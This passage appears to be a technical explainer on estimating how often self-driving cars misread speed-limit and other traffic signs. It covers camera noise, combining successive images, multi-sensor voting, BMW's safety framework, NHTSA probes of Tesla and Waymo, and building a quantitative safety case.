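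Suppose that in one encounter in a million the lens is so dirty that the detector misses everything. Those encounters alone would make crashes 200 million times as frequent as estimated. In principle, a simple fix is to draw the state of the lens once at the start of each simulated drive and keep it for the whole drive. The developer then needs to know how often lenses get that dirty, which can't be learned by sampling from the existing model.

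### Combining successive readings

Groß, Kläs and colleagues measured how much repeated looks at a traffic sign help (*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, 2023). They took 1,307 series of GTSRB images, each showing a car's approach to one sign, and split them into training, calibration and test sets. They then added simulated rain, darkness, haze, dirt, condensation on the lens and other defects, in combinations based on German weather records. Most of these stayed the same throughout a series, as they would on a real approach.

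The network misread 7.89% of the images. When the researchers took the most frequent label so far, with ties going to the latest reading, the error rate fell by roughly half, to 3.69% after ten images. If errors had been independent, it would have been at most 0.03%, more than 250 times lower than the rate for single images.

A car also needs an estimate of how likely its current label is to be wrong. Groß and colleagues get this from an uncertainty wrapper, a separate program that doesn't use the network's internal workings. The wrapper is a decision tree that sorts cases by factors such as rain or blur. Each final branch holds at least 200 calibration cases, and the share of errors among them gives an upper bound on the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

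Their extension adds four facts about the series: the number of readings, the share that agree with the current vote, the number of different labels so far, and the total certainty of the agreeing readings. They compared it with simpler ways of combining the uncertainties of single readings. The second column below is a made-up example. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the estimated chance and what happened, so lower is better. Overconfidence is the part of that score due to underestimating the error rate.

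| Method | Result for readings with 5%, 10% and 20% uncertainty | Brier score | Overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multiply them | 0.1% | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 5% | 0.0481 | 0.00018 |
| Take the highest | 20% | 0.0588 | 0.0000005 |
| Decision tree with facts about the series | depends on the series | 0.0356 | 0 |

Multiplying the uncertainties is correct only for independent errors, and it was badly overconfident. Taking the highest uncertainty was safe, but it overestimated the risk in most cases, so a car using it would slow down unnecessarily. The tree did best, and in 65.9% of cases it could give its lowest uncertainty, 0.72%.

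That bound is useful to a car deciding whether to act on a label or wait for another image, but it is still 720 times the illustrative risk budget of 1 in 100,000 per encounter. Guaranteeing 1 in 100,000 at the same confidence would take about 690,000 independent, error-free cases in a single branch. The calibration set contained 392 series, each in 28 versions with different weather, and all versions of a series show the same sign. If the calculation counts those versions as independent, the 99.9% confidence is somewhat optimistic.

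### Locking onto a label

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) presents Edge-TSR, a sign reader that runs on a small computer costing 399 dollars. It detects signs in every third video image, tracks each sign from image to image, and stores the sign's last five labels. Once at least three of the five match with sufficient average confidence, it locks onto that label. The locked label changes only if another label reaches at least three of the five with clearly higher average confidence.

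The researchers tested the system on night-time video from India. In dense city traffic, labelling each image separately gave the right label for 64.75% of the visible signs, counting every sign in every image. The full system reached 75.33%, while voting without locking reached only 65.17%. Locking onto the first confident label without a vote reached 62.64%, which was worse than labelling each image separately, because it often preserved a momentary error.

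Locking also reduced how often the label changed between consecutive images, from 2.23% to 0.69%. A steady label is easier for the planner to use, but Mishra and colleagues point out that a system that always gives the same wrong answer is also perfectly consistent. Locking is particularly risky at the start of an approach, when the sign is small and hard to read. Groß and colleagues found that the error rate fell as the car got closer. If three poor early readings are all 70, the better readings that follow have to override the lock before the car returns to 20.

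Adding the same tracking, memory and filtering rules to another sign reader, YOLO-TS, lowered its accuracy from 72.90% to 66.98%. The drop may have come from filtering and tracking rather than locking, since a filtering rule that discards small advertisements relabelled 13.4% of YOLO-TS's detections as unknown, and the tracker dropped another 7.4%. Even so, a developer can't assume that a memory layer will improve every classifier.

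The faster a car travels, the fewer readings it can take of each sign. In a road trial, the system searched for signs about five times a second, so at 71 km/h the car travelled about 4 metres between readings. Getting three readings that agree takes at least 0.4 seconds, in which the car travels about 8 metres. A sign that stays visible for two or three seconds allows time for this, but one hidden behind a lorry until late may not.

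The experiment also shows that accuracy on selected photographs is a poor guide to accuracy on video. Three existing sign readers scored 90 to 94% on a standard measure of detection when tested on photographs, but 60 to 70% on the recordings those photographs came from. The compilers had left out images with severe glare or blur. Such images are the most likely to come in long runs, so excluding them removes much of the dependence between frames as well as many of the errors.

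### Three sensors, two of which must detect

Different kinds of sensor offer a better chance of independent failures than repeated images from one camera. Werling and colleagues give an example with a camera, a radar and a lidar. The car brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect one, so a single faulty sensor can neither prevent braking nor cause it. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The Bayesian estimate (k + 1)/(n + 2) gives

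p₁ = 1/1,002, p₂ = 2/1,002, p₃ = 3/1,002

The car fails to brake when at least two sensors miss. If they fail independently, the probability is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ = 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. The last term corrects for counting the case of three misses three times. Testing the whole system without looking at its parts would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, so the calculation saves 99% of the testing. (A later example in the paper prints the same three estimates as 1, 2 and 3 in 10,000, but the formula gives 1, 2 and 3 in 1,000.)

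Now add a common cause. Suppose that in 1 encounter in 10,000, spray from a lorry blinds at least two of the sensors. The total becomes

0.0001 + 0.000011 = 0.000111

which is ten times the original figure, and 90% of it comes from the spray. Better sensors would hardly help. If each one missed half as many pedestrians in ordinary conditions, the independent part would fall to a quarter, but the total would fall by only 7%.

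The test of 1,000 encounters is too small to show whether such a cause exists. There is a 90% chance that none of the encounters involves spray. Even if no two sensors missed the same pedestrian in the test, the rule of three would only show that joint failures are rarer than 3 in 1,000, which is about 270 times the predicted figure. Most of the support for 1.1 in 100,000 therefore comes from the assumption of independence, which Werling and colleagues describe as suitable for a first analysis. To confirm the figure directly, a developer would again need hundreds of thousands of encounters.

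A common cause can matter even if it doesn't blind the sensors completely. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of pedestrians in heavy rain and 0.05% otherwise, and that 1 encounter in 100 happens in heavy rain. Each sensor then misses about 1 in 1,000 overall. Multiplying these averages gives a joint failure rate of 3 in a million, but calculating heavy rain and other conditions separately gives 73 in a million, nearly 25 times as high.

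There is less choice of sensor for signs, because radar can't read a printed number. A second camera has its own pixel noise, but the same sun and faded paint affect both cameras. A map fails for different reasons, so it is a better second source. Suppose the camera reads a limit too high at 1 sign in 10,000, the map gives too high a limit at 1 in 100, and the car obeys the lower of the two. If the errors are independent, both limits are too high at 1 sign in a million. But roadworks can cause both errors at once, by putting temporary signs at odd angles and making the map out of date. If half of the camera's errors happen at roadworks missing from the map, both limits are too high at about 5 signs in 100,000. The first rate is a tenth of the illustrative budget of 1 in 100,000, and the second is about five times the budget.

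### Several networks reading one image

Several networks can also read the same image. Gao and colleagues combined the three networks they had ranked by the severity of their errors. On unaltered images, AlexNet misread 5.83%, VGG16 2.63% and EfficientNetB0 1.87%. A majority vote can be wrong only if at least two networks are wrong, which would happen on 0.3% of images if their errors were independent. The vote was wrong on 2.12%, seven times that rate and slightly more than EfficientNetB0 alone.

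The three networks had learned from the same training images. They also received identical pixels, noise included, because sensor noise enters an image before any network processes it. They may respond to the noise differently, but a sign that is hard for one network is often hard for the others.

Adding up the three networks' scores for each class, with more weight for the safer networks, worked better than counting labels. It reduced the error rate to 1.60% and produced 11 severe errors among 6,315 images, compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0 alone. That is a modest gain for running three networks, and differences of a few errors could be due to chance.

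Most of the experiment concerns deliberate attacks. The researchers altered images by small amounts chosen to cause errors, either in one step or in ten successive steps. On a new division of the test images, with the smaller of the two attack strengths, the accuracies were:

| Method | No attack | One-step attack | Ten-step attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet alone | 94.28% | 92.95% | 46.90% |
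| Majority vote | 97.89% | 97.66% | 61.74% |
| Weighted vote on labels | 98.16% | 97.82% | 60.74% |
| Weighted sum of scores | 98.35% | 98.15% | 62.20% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that several networks together resist attacks much better than one. The comparison with AlexNet, the weakest of the three, makes the benefit look larger than it is. In the weighted vote on labels, EfficientNetB0 apparently has more than half the total weight, so the vote always returns its label. The vote's accuracy of 60.74% under the stronger attack is therefore probably that of EfficientNetB0 alone on the same images, and the best combination is only 1.5 percentage points more accurate.

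EfficientNetB0's accuracy under that attack, reported separately, is lower, at 55.47%. This is probably because the researchers attacked each network with images made to fool that network, but tested the combinations on images made to fool AlexNet. An attacker who knew about all three networks could target them together.

These results concern adversarial perturbations, not random noise, so they can't provide a failure probability for a camera. The errors on unaltered images are better evidence because they show that three networks can agree on a wrong label even without an attack.

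### From hazard to vehicle in BMW's framework

Werling and colleagues show how to extend such numbers to the whole car. Their framework underlies BMW's traffic-jam system, the company's first at Level 3, where the driver must take over when asked. They warn that they chose the paper's examples, particularly the numbers, for clarity over realism. The sensor misses above and all the accident rates, budgets and simulation results below are illustrative and do not describe BMW's actual car.

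The work starts with what the vehicle might do wrong, whatever the cause. For each hazard scenario, the team multiplies four factors:

injury rate = rate of the scenario × P(wrong behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury)

Each probability assumes that the steps before it have happened. In the main example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens once in 50 hours. If the self-driving car didn't react, it would always crash, and 1 crash in 10 would be fatal, giving one death every 500 hours. The team allows one death in a billion hours from this scenario, so the car may fail to react in at most 1 encounter in 2 million.

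The team can accept a hazard without any countermeasure if it is rare enough, as in the paper's example of a tree falling just in front of the car. It can also remove a feature, such as automatic lane changes, if the feature would need better sensors than the car has. The stopped vehicle is too common a hazard to accept, and the affected feature is too central to remove, so the team needs a design that can meet the limit. Because testing 2 million staged encounters is infeasible, the design uses three sensors with a two-out-of-three vote.

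### Measuring the components

The next step is to find out what makes each sensor perform badly. Specialists list possible causes and test them on a track with dummy obstacles. They record the raw sensor data so they can rerun the same encounters with each new software version instead of staging them again.

Experiments that change one condition at a time can miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. In an example with four conditions, 100 such experiments failed to show that the angle of the stopped vehicle mattered. A set of 96 experiments covering all 16 combinations of high and low values showed that it did, and that its effect depended on the speed of the approaching car.

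The framework then describes each sensor by the distance at which it detects the obstacle, instead of only whether it detects it. A car at 60 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 20 metres to stop. If it starts braking 15 metres from the obstacle, it slows to about 30 km/h before hitting it. Counting every late detection as a total failure would therefore overstate the harm. The framework gives complete misses a separate failure probability, estimated from counts.

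A Bayesian network connects all these quantities. It is a diagram whose arrows show which quantities influence which others, with a probability distribution for each quantity. Speed, for instance, has arrows to the detection distances of all three sensors, so a fast approach shortens all three. The framework represents common causes that the team has identified in this way. Another example in the paper is a stationary object that both radar and lidar have trouble separating from the background. Data from customers' cars show how often conditions such as speed and the obstacle's position occur together.

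Some dependence remains after this. For example, the errors in a camera's position and speed estimates are correlated because it calculates speed from successive positions. Werling and colleagues recommend modelling such correlations explicitly. Hardware and software faults are handled separately, mostly through the design and testing rules of ISO 26262.

### Simulating the whole encounter

The team can now simulate the encounter from start to finish:

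1. Draw the conditions, such as the car's speed and the type and position of the stopped vehicle.
2. Draw each sensor's detection distance, given those conditions.
3. Start emergency braking when the second of the three sensors calls for it.
4. Calculate the collision speed, if there is a collision.
5. Calculate the chance of an injury from that speed and the masses of the vehicles.

Across 100,000 such encounters, the average chance of a severe or fatal injury was 5.6 in 100,000 (95% interval about 4.5 to 6.7). At one encounter every 50 hours, that is 1.1 injuries per million hours. In the example, human drivers cause 0.15 per million hours in comparable traffic, so this scenario alone causes more than seven times the injuries allowed for the whole vehicle.

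The interval covers only the randomness of the simulation. If the diagram lacks an arrow between two sensors that fail together, simulating a million encounters instead of 100,000 will narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

Simple formulas for the car's motion make it easy to simulate millions of encounters. Running the car's real software in each encounter is much slower, so Werling and colleagues recommend importance sampling or splitting in that case. These techniques for finding rare noise patterns in a single image can also find rare combinations of conditions on the road, provided that the Bayesian network gives the correct probabilities for those combinations.

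Sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs contribute most to the risk. In the example, the car's own speed contributes most, because a fast car detects the obstacle later and needs longer to stop. More accurate control of the brakes would hardly help. The data from customers' cars show that vehicles stop between lanes when the next lane is congested, so the team limits how much faster the car may drive than the traffic beside it, and sets that limit to bring the estimated risk within the budget. The team decides against shortening the delay before the sensors confirm an obstacle, because that would cause more unnecessary braking, and against lowering the top speed, because that would make the system available too rarely.

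A developer could treat a misread speed limit the same way. The scenario would be the approach to a 20 sign, and the developer would measure how far before or after the sign the car settles on the right limit. The simulation would draw the state of the sign, the light and the lens once per approach, then new camera noise for each image, and finally whether the map is up to date, given the kind of road. Local failure probabilities would account for the variation from image to image. Data on everything drawn only once per approach has to come from observations on the road.

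## When real driving differs from the noise model

A developer tests a sign reader with simulated camera noise and estimates that it misreads one sign encounter in a million, with a relative error of 10%. On the road, though, 1 encounter in 1,000 takes place in conditions that the simulation left out, such as a low sun behind the sign, and there the car misreads 1 sign in 100. The overall failure probability is then

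0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000 per encounter. This is 11 times the estimate, and 91% of it comes from the rare conditions. With 100 times as many simulated trials, the relative error would shrink to 1%, and the estimate would still be 11 times too low.

How much the rare conditions contribute depends on how often they occur and how often the car fails in them, and a developer can measure the two separately. About 300 encounters in low sun without a misreading would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability there is below 1 in 100. Waiting for 300 such encounters to happen by chance would take 300,000 encounters overall, or 30,000 hours at ten relevant signs an hour. The developer can use recordings from ordinary cars to find out how often the sun is low, because this does not require observing any failures.

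### What the noise model leaves out

Sensor noise differs from one image to the next, but glare, fog and dirt on the lens usually last for the whole approach to a sign. They change the image systematically, reducing the margin by moving the image towards the decision boundary. If fog halves the contrast between the digits and their background, it may roughly halve the margin. Halving the margin has the same effect as doubling the noise, and can make failures thousands of times as frequent for an otherwise clear image. Combining successive images averages out some of the noise but doesn't remove the effect of the fog, which is present in all of them.

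Other differences are in the sign itself. Paint fades, stickers cover digits, and a flickering LED sign may be partly dark in any one image. Another country may use a different design for the same rule. A classifier can misread such signs even without noise, and a test that adds noise only to correctly classified images will miss these errors.

Cameras also change with age. Pixels die and stones scratch the glass in front of the lens, so a noise model measured on a new camera gradually becomes less accurate. A developer can measure cameras from old cars, but this isn't possible yet for a new camera model.

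### Foreign signs and rare classes

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect of unfamiliar signs with TS-1M, their worldwide dataset. They trained and tested 19 networks, and for each of ten public datasets they also trained versions without that dataset. If the dataset came from one region, they removed all other training images from that region as well. They also reported results for rare classes, those with fewer than 40 test images, and for small images of less than 30 by 30 pixels, which is how distant signs appear. A class that rare has fewer than about 180 training images. The shares of images that four of the networks misread were:

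| Network | Full test set | Held-out datasets, average | Rare classes | Small images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MobileNetV3 | 7.4% | 11.1% | 19.1% | 12.1% |
| ResNet50 | 7.4% | 11.0% | 16.2% | 12.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 5.7% | 8.6% | 12.2% | 9.1% |
| CLIP | 4.7% | 6.5% | 7.1% | 6.9% |

MobileNetV3 is small enough for a cheap onboard computer. CLIP is about 60 times as large, and it had the lowest error rate of all 19 networks in the first two columns and on rare classes. It was pretrained on pictures and captions before the researchers trained it on signs.

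The German signs allow a rough comparison with the GTSRB competition. The winning committee, which had trained on German signs, misread 0.54% of the test images. The networks trained without German signs misread between 5.0% and 9.9%, at least nine times the committee's rate. Part of this gap arises because the newer networks sort signs into 454 classes instead of 43, but it is still large enough to concern anyone who plans to sell a car in a new country.

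The increase in errors also depends heavily on the network. On Polish signs, ResNet50 misread 15.4% of the images and CLIP only 2.8%. CLIP's earlier training may have included pictures of Polish signs, because the researchers could exclude them only from their own training data. They caution that the networks differ in design and earlier training, so the results don't show that learning from captions caused CLIP's lower error rate.

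The first two columns of the table cover different images, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliar signs. The full test set may also be too easy. Zhao and colleagues divided their data by original image, not by physical sign, so photographs of one sign taken moments apart may be in both the training and the test set. The GTSRB's developers kept such photographs together to avoid this. Excluding whole datasets largely removes the problem, so the second column is the better guide to performance on signs a network wasn't trained on.

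Rare classes can dominate a risk estimate. If 1 encounter in 1,000 involves a class as rare as these, ConvNeXt's 12.2% error rate would add about 1.2 errors per 10,000 encounters to the overall rate, which is 12 times the illustrative budget of 1 in 100,000. That error rate is per image, but a network that has not learned a sign's design is likely to misread it throughout the approach, so voting over many images would help little.

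One experiment in the same paper tested the effect of changing the text inputs rather than the image quality. The researchers trained CLIP to match each sign with its class name. When they added a description of the scene and the traffic rule to each name only at test time, accuracy fell from 95.5% to 67.4%. When they also included the descriptions in training, accuracy was 95.8%. A developer who changes any input after training, even by adding correct information, needs to repeat the tests.

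In the TS-1M field experiment, a test vehicle with cameras and lidar drove a 1.4 km route on university roads. It placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map and labeled each with its predicted class and a written version of its rule. The experiment demonstrates how to build such a map, but the route is much too short to measure the error rate. Even if all 34 signs were read correctly, that would only show that the error rate is below about 8%.

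### Correcting the estimate

The most direct remedy is to fit the noise model to recorded data. A developer photographs test charts at each gain setting and over a range of temperatures, measures how the pixel values vary, and checks the result against images from cars in use. Ten thousand images give a good estimate of the standard deviation, but almost no direct evidence about the one-in-a-million noise patterns that make the classifier misread a clear sign. The developer still has to assume how the distribution behaves for patterns that rare.

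The fitted noise level is also uncertain, and because clear images are so sensitive to it, a developer should report a range. For an image with a margin of 1 and a flat boundary, the formula gives:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Local failure probability |
| --- | --- |
| 0.18 | 1.4 in 100 million |
| 0.20 | 2.9 in 10 million |
| 0.22 | 2.7 in a million |

If the noise level is uncertain by 10% in either direction, the highest estimated misread rate is about 200 times the lowest. If the low, middle and high noise levels are equally plausible, the average rate is 1 in a million, or 3.5 times the rate at the middle level. Quoting only the result for the best-fitting noise level therefore understates both the expected rate and the uncertainty. A range over noise levels still doesn't account for fog, or for a sign that the classifier misreads without noise.

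For those, the developer can estimate the failure probability in each driving condition and weight it by how often the condition occurs, as in the earlier example of daylight and dusk. Weather records can supply some of these frequencies, as they did for Groß and colleagues' simulated defects, but an estimate weighted for Munich in summer doesn't apply to Oslo in winter. Combinations of conditions also need their own terms, because a dirty lens may be harmless until the sun shines on it.

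The sum also omits any condition that nobody has listed. Recorded driving can put an upper bound on how common such conditions are. If a developer examines 100,000 randomly chosen encounters and every one fits a listed condition, unlisted conditions make up less than about 3 in 100,000 encounters, at 95% confidence. In the worst case, the car misreads every sign in those conditions, which would add 3 in 100,000 to the failure probability, or three times the illustrative budget. Reducing this allowance to a tenth of the budget would require examining 3 million encounters without finding an unlisted condition.

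Developers often simulate the rarer conditions because real recordings of them are scarce, and they can check a simulation by comparing its failures with real ones. If the simulation is accurate, a classifier that misreads 1% of signs in simulated fog should misread about 1% in real fog and confuse the same signs. With 10 misreadings in 1,000 real encounters in fog, the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so the comparison would reveal a simulated rate that was wrong by a factor of three, but not one that was wrong by 50%. Where real failures are as rare as one in a million, there will be none to compare. A simulation that passes this check in dense fog may still be wrong about slight haze.

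### Tesla's cameras in glare and dust

A car can also monitor its images and warn the driver or slow down when they become unreliable. In the opening example, a monitor that caught 90% of the hard encounters would reduce the overall rate from 1.1 in 100,000 to 2 in a million, if the car then responded safely. That calculation assumes that the monitor works equally well whether or not the car is about to misread the sign. The monitor and the sign-reading program use the same images, so the encounters that the monitor misses may include a large share of the misreadings.

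False alarms limit how sensitive such a monitor can be. If it also reacts to 1% of ordinary encounters, 11 out of 12 alarms will be false, because ordinary encounters are much more common than the ones it is meant to detect. Developers then have a reason to make the monitor less sensitive or its warnings less intrusive.

Tesla uses a monitor of this kind in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-only driver assistance system that requires an attentive driver. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the monitor detects glare, fog and airborne dust and warns drivers in time. The crashes under investigation concern vehicles ahead more than signs, but the same conditions also obscure signs.

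NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 based on four crash reports. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which it estimates covers 3.2 million vehicles. This step is required before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla a long list of more questions, with answers due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the probe as still under way.

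NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, with one death and one injury. Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. In the crashes the agency has reviewed, it found that the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

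NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a defect. It writes that the data "raise concerns", and its July letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), still refers to an "alleged defect". Six more incidents are only potentially related. The agency suspects that some crashes went unreported, because Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented a uniform search for them. Tesla has publicly claimed that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem with glare, and NHTSA asks in the letter for the tests behind that claim.

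Calculating a failure probability from the nine crashes would require knowing how far the cars drove in poor visibility, which nobody outside Tesla knows. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode, but not by visibility. It has also asked how far away the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses the monitor produced. A developer would need the same figures to calculate a weighted sum over conditions. The agency's questions about the balance between misses and false alarms include what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking, and why a 2024 update turned the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime.

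### Why road tests remain necessary

Driving on public roads can reveal conditions that nobody thought to include in simulations or track tests. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing the road testing needed to show that a vehicle's remaining risk is acceptable. They asked whether each method's reduction in testing can be calculated, what could make its result invalid, which steps of the argument are missing, and whether it works without access to the system's internals. Several methods showed promise, but all had missing steps or other substantial shortcomings, and the review found no alternative that could fully replace road tests. This conclusion is more credible because the work's funder, a division of the car parts supplier Continental, would benefit from shorter tests.

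Betschinske and colleagues distinguish the risk in a single scenario from the average risk that a system poses to society, and the two need different evidence. A noise test on one image provides evidence about the risk in a single scenario. The average risk also depends on how often each scenario occurs, including scenarios that nobody has described. ISO 21448 requires developers to assess these unknown scenarios too.

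Road tests can't fully answer the question either. According to the review, the usual calculation requires an infeasible amount of driving for highly automated vehicles. For cars that let the driver look away under certain conditions, a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, suggests that about as much test driving as for current driver assistance "seems appropriate". That much driving may be too little to confirm a very low failure rate.

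Road testing that is too short to confirm the misreading rate can still reveal conditions missing from the noise model. A drive past 30,000 signs has a 95% chance of including a given condition that occurs at 1 encounter in 10,000. At ten signs an hour, that takes 3,000 hours, a tenth of the time needed to confirm a misreading rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer can then reproduce the new condition on a track or in simulation and measure the failure probability there. This only works if someone recognises the condition as new, which is hard unless the car misreads the sign.

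### What fleet mileage adds

Cars in commercial service drive far more miles than test cars. Suppose a company's driverless taxis have driven 270 million miles, with far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads.

Such evidence does not depend on a noise model, because the cars have met glare, dirty lenses and worn signs as often as these occur where they drive, including in combinations that nobody had listed. The distance is also large enough to test the illustrative limit of one harmful event from misread signs per million hours. At an average of 20 mph, 270 million miles take 13.5 million hours, so a fleet exactly at the limit would have about 13 or 14 such events. If investigators had examined every crash and found none caused by a misread sign, the rate would be below one in 4.5 million hours, at 95% confidence.

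A crash total alone doesn't separate crashes by cause. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes and the driverless taxis had 18, one of them caused by a misread sign. If the sign reader made twice as many errors, there would be 19 crashes, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%, which is less than the total would vary by chance. A reliable map or careful planner can also prevent most crashes after a misreading, so the taxis could have a good safety record even with a poor sign reader. The sign reader's errors would become dangerous if the company moved to a city with a worse map.

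Crash totals can miss problems such as failing to stop for a school bus. American school buses extend a stop sign on an arm while children get on or off. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had driven past school buses in Atlanta and Austin with the arm out and red lights flashing. Waymo recalled its software and finished updating the entire fleet in November 2025. NHTSA has since opened a new inquiry because most of the reported incidents occurred after the update.

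The cause is still unknown, and it may lie in the planner rather than perception. The count alone doesn't show whether the update reduced the rate, since the fleet may have driven further or people may have reported more incidents afterwards. Passing a stopped bus usually doesn't cause a crash, so a company that tracked only crashes could easily overlook the behaviour.

Software that the company no longer uses also drove some of the fleet's miles. If the fleet drives 10 million miles between updates at 20 mph, each version accumulates 500,000 hours. Even with no harmful misreadings, 500,000 hours only show that the rate is below 6 per million hours, which is six times the limit. To count hours from earlier versions, the developer has to argue that the update didn't make sign reading worse. Running the new version on recorded encounters can support that argument, but the recordings contain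 few examples of rare conditions.

### Checking the estimate after release

Counting misreadings is a much quicker check than counting crashes. A thousand cars that each drive eight hours a day and pass ten relevant signs an hour have 2.4 million encounters in 30 days. If the noise-based estimate of one in a million were right, they would misread two or three signs. At the true rate in the opening example, they would misread about 26, far too many to be due to chance. The recordings would also show that most of these misreadings happened in low sun, so the developer would know to add low sun to the model.

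ISO 21448 requires developers to set up this kind of monitoring. According to Betschinske and colleagues, it includes checking whether the estimate of remaining risk at release was accurate.

The main obstacle to counting misreadings in real driving is that the car doesn't register them as errors. The developer can look for cases where the camera disagrees with the map, or where one car reads a sign differently from others that pass it. People then check the recordings to determine which source was wrong. This finds misreadings caused by passing glare, but it can miss a sign so worn that every car misreads it, because the cars agree with each other and an old map may contain the same wrong limit. Checking a random sample of encounters where the sources agree would reveal these misreadings only if they are fairly common. If 10,000 sampled encounters contain no errors, hidden misreadings could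 still affect up to 3 in 10,000.

Monitoring also finds problems only after customers have encountered them. In the example, if 1 in 100 misreadings caused harm, 26 misreadings a month would lead to a harmful event about every four months. A developer can limit the harm by starting with a few cars in easy conditions and expanding as the count of encounters grows. Updating the classifier restarts the count of misreadings, but the fleet's data on how often each condition occurs remains useful for the next estimate.

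## What the estimate contributes to a safety case

An estimate of how often noise causes misreadings supports one of several claims in a safety case. The safety case must also show that the noise model fits the camera, that the car stays within its operational design domain, that it runs the software the developer tested, and that it copes with everything besides noise that it encounters on the road.

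### A small safety case for speed limits

Consider a car that drives itself on German roads. Its developer claims that misread speed limits create no unreasonable risk there, and sets the illustrative budget of 1 misread sign in 100,000 encounters, or 10 in a million, as the target. Four smaller claims share that budget:

| Claim | Allowed misreadings per million encounters | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
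| Camera noise rarely changes the reading of a clear sign | 1 | Splitting or importance sampling, checked by counting failures at a higher noise level |
| The car rarely misreads signs because of low sun, fog, rain or a dirty lens | 4 | Tests in each condition, weighted by how often it occurs |
| The car rarely misreads worn, covered or unusual signs | 3 | Photographs of a random sample of signs on these roads |
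| The car rarely meets conditions that nobody tested | 2 | Recorded drives, map and position data |

The noise estimate is evidence for the first row only. To obtain it, the developer estimates local failure probabilities for a representative sample of clear signs, then simulates how the car combines successive images. The result holds under certain conditions. Write A for the event that the noise model matches the camera, the car is inside its operational design domain, and the sign is clear. Then

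P(misread) ≤ P(misread | A) + P(not A)

This bound treats every encounter outside those conditions as a misreading. With a noise estimate of 1 in a million, the bound is low enough to meet the target only if A fails in at most 9 encounters in a million, and low sun alone is probably more common than that. In the second and third rows, the developer avoids this problem by measuring how often the car misreads signs in low sun and signs with faded paint, instead of assuming that it always does. The worst-case assumption then applies only to the last row.

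To support the figure in that row, the developer must show that untested conditions occur in at most 2 encounters in a million. This takes about 1.5 million randomly chosen encounters with no untested conditions, or 150,000 hours of driving. Making the noise estimate ten times smaller would only lower the total from 10 in a million to 9.1.

The noise estimate is more useful for rejecting a design than for accepting one. If noise alone makes the car misread 5 clear signs in 100,000, its error rate is already five times the whole budget, and the claim fails however well the car handles fog or worn signs. A developer can find this out on a computer before the first road test, provided the noise model isn't too pessimistic.

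The first row also depends on the car running the tested software. Developers often round off a network's parameters to fit it on a smaller chip. If rounding reduces an image's margin from 1 to 0.95, with noise at 0.20, the local failure probability rises from 2.9 in 10 million to 1 in a million. The developer can easily check for such differences by running the same noisy images on the car's own computer and comparing the scores, then having the car confirm at every start that its files match the tested ones. The noise model needs more attention, because a supplier who changes the sensor or the image processing also changes the noise.

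### A numerical target and a duty to do better

Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) give a more general form of this argument in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*. Their safety case splits near the top into two branches, a structure they first proposed in 2021. One branch is meant to show that the system meets a numerical target at a stated level of confidence, and the other that the developer has reduced risk as far as reasonably practicable.

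Neither branch is enough alone. A developer may have done everything practicable and still have a network that misses one stop sign in 200. That network would fail the numerical branch and stay off the road. The branch that requires everything practicable matters when the numerical target is lenient. Kläs and colleagues give the example of a new warning against operator errors that carry very little risk. Even an unreliable warning may be better than none, so the target can be low, but the developer should still make cheap improvements.

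In one branch, better training data and analysis of the network's errors during development support the claim that risk is as low as practicable. In the other, tests on unseen data support the numerical claim. Specification and operation matter to both. Searching for failing noise patterns and retraining the network on them therefore belongs to the first branch, and estimating the finished network's failure probability belongs to the second.

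Safety standards have traditionally set no failure probabilities for software, because software in the same state always gives the same output for the same input. A sign classifier likewise always gives the same label for exactly the same pixels. But Kläs and colleagues argue that faults remain in any learned component, and that a developer can estimate how likely an input is to trigger one. This reasoning applies well to random camera noise, which gives the classifier slightly different pixels every time.

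### Combining tests, scope, monitoring and labels

The paper's example is a component that looks for stop signs. It violates safety if it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that its answer may be wrong. The target is to show, with 99.99% confidence, that the probability of such a violation is below 0.002 per image of a stop sign.

With testing alone, the component must miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 images to pass. A component exactly at the target would miss 200 on average, but the limit is lower so that a pass gives high confidence that the component meets the target.

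The test covers German public roads, but the car may cross into France, or Germany may redesign its signs. Let t be the upper confidence bound from the test and o the chance that the component is outside its intended scope. Assuming that it always fails there,

P(violation) ≤ t(1 − o) + o

If o is 0.0005, t may be at most 0.0015.

A runtime monitor that detects a share d of the failures earns some of this back:

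P(violation) ≤ t(1 − o − d) + o

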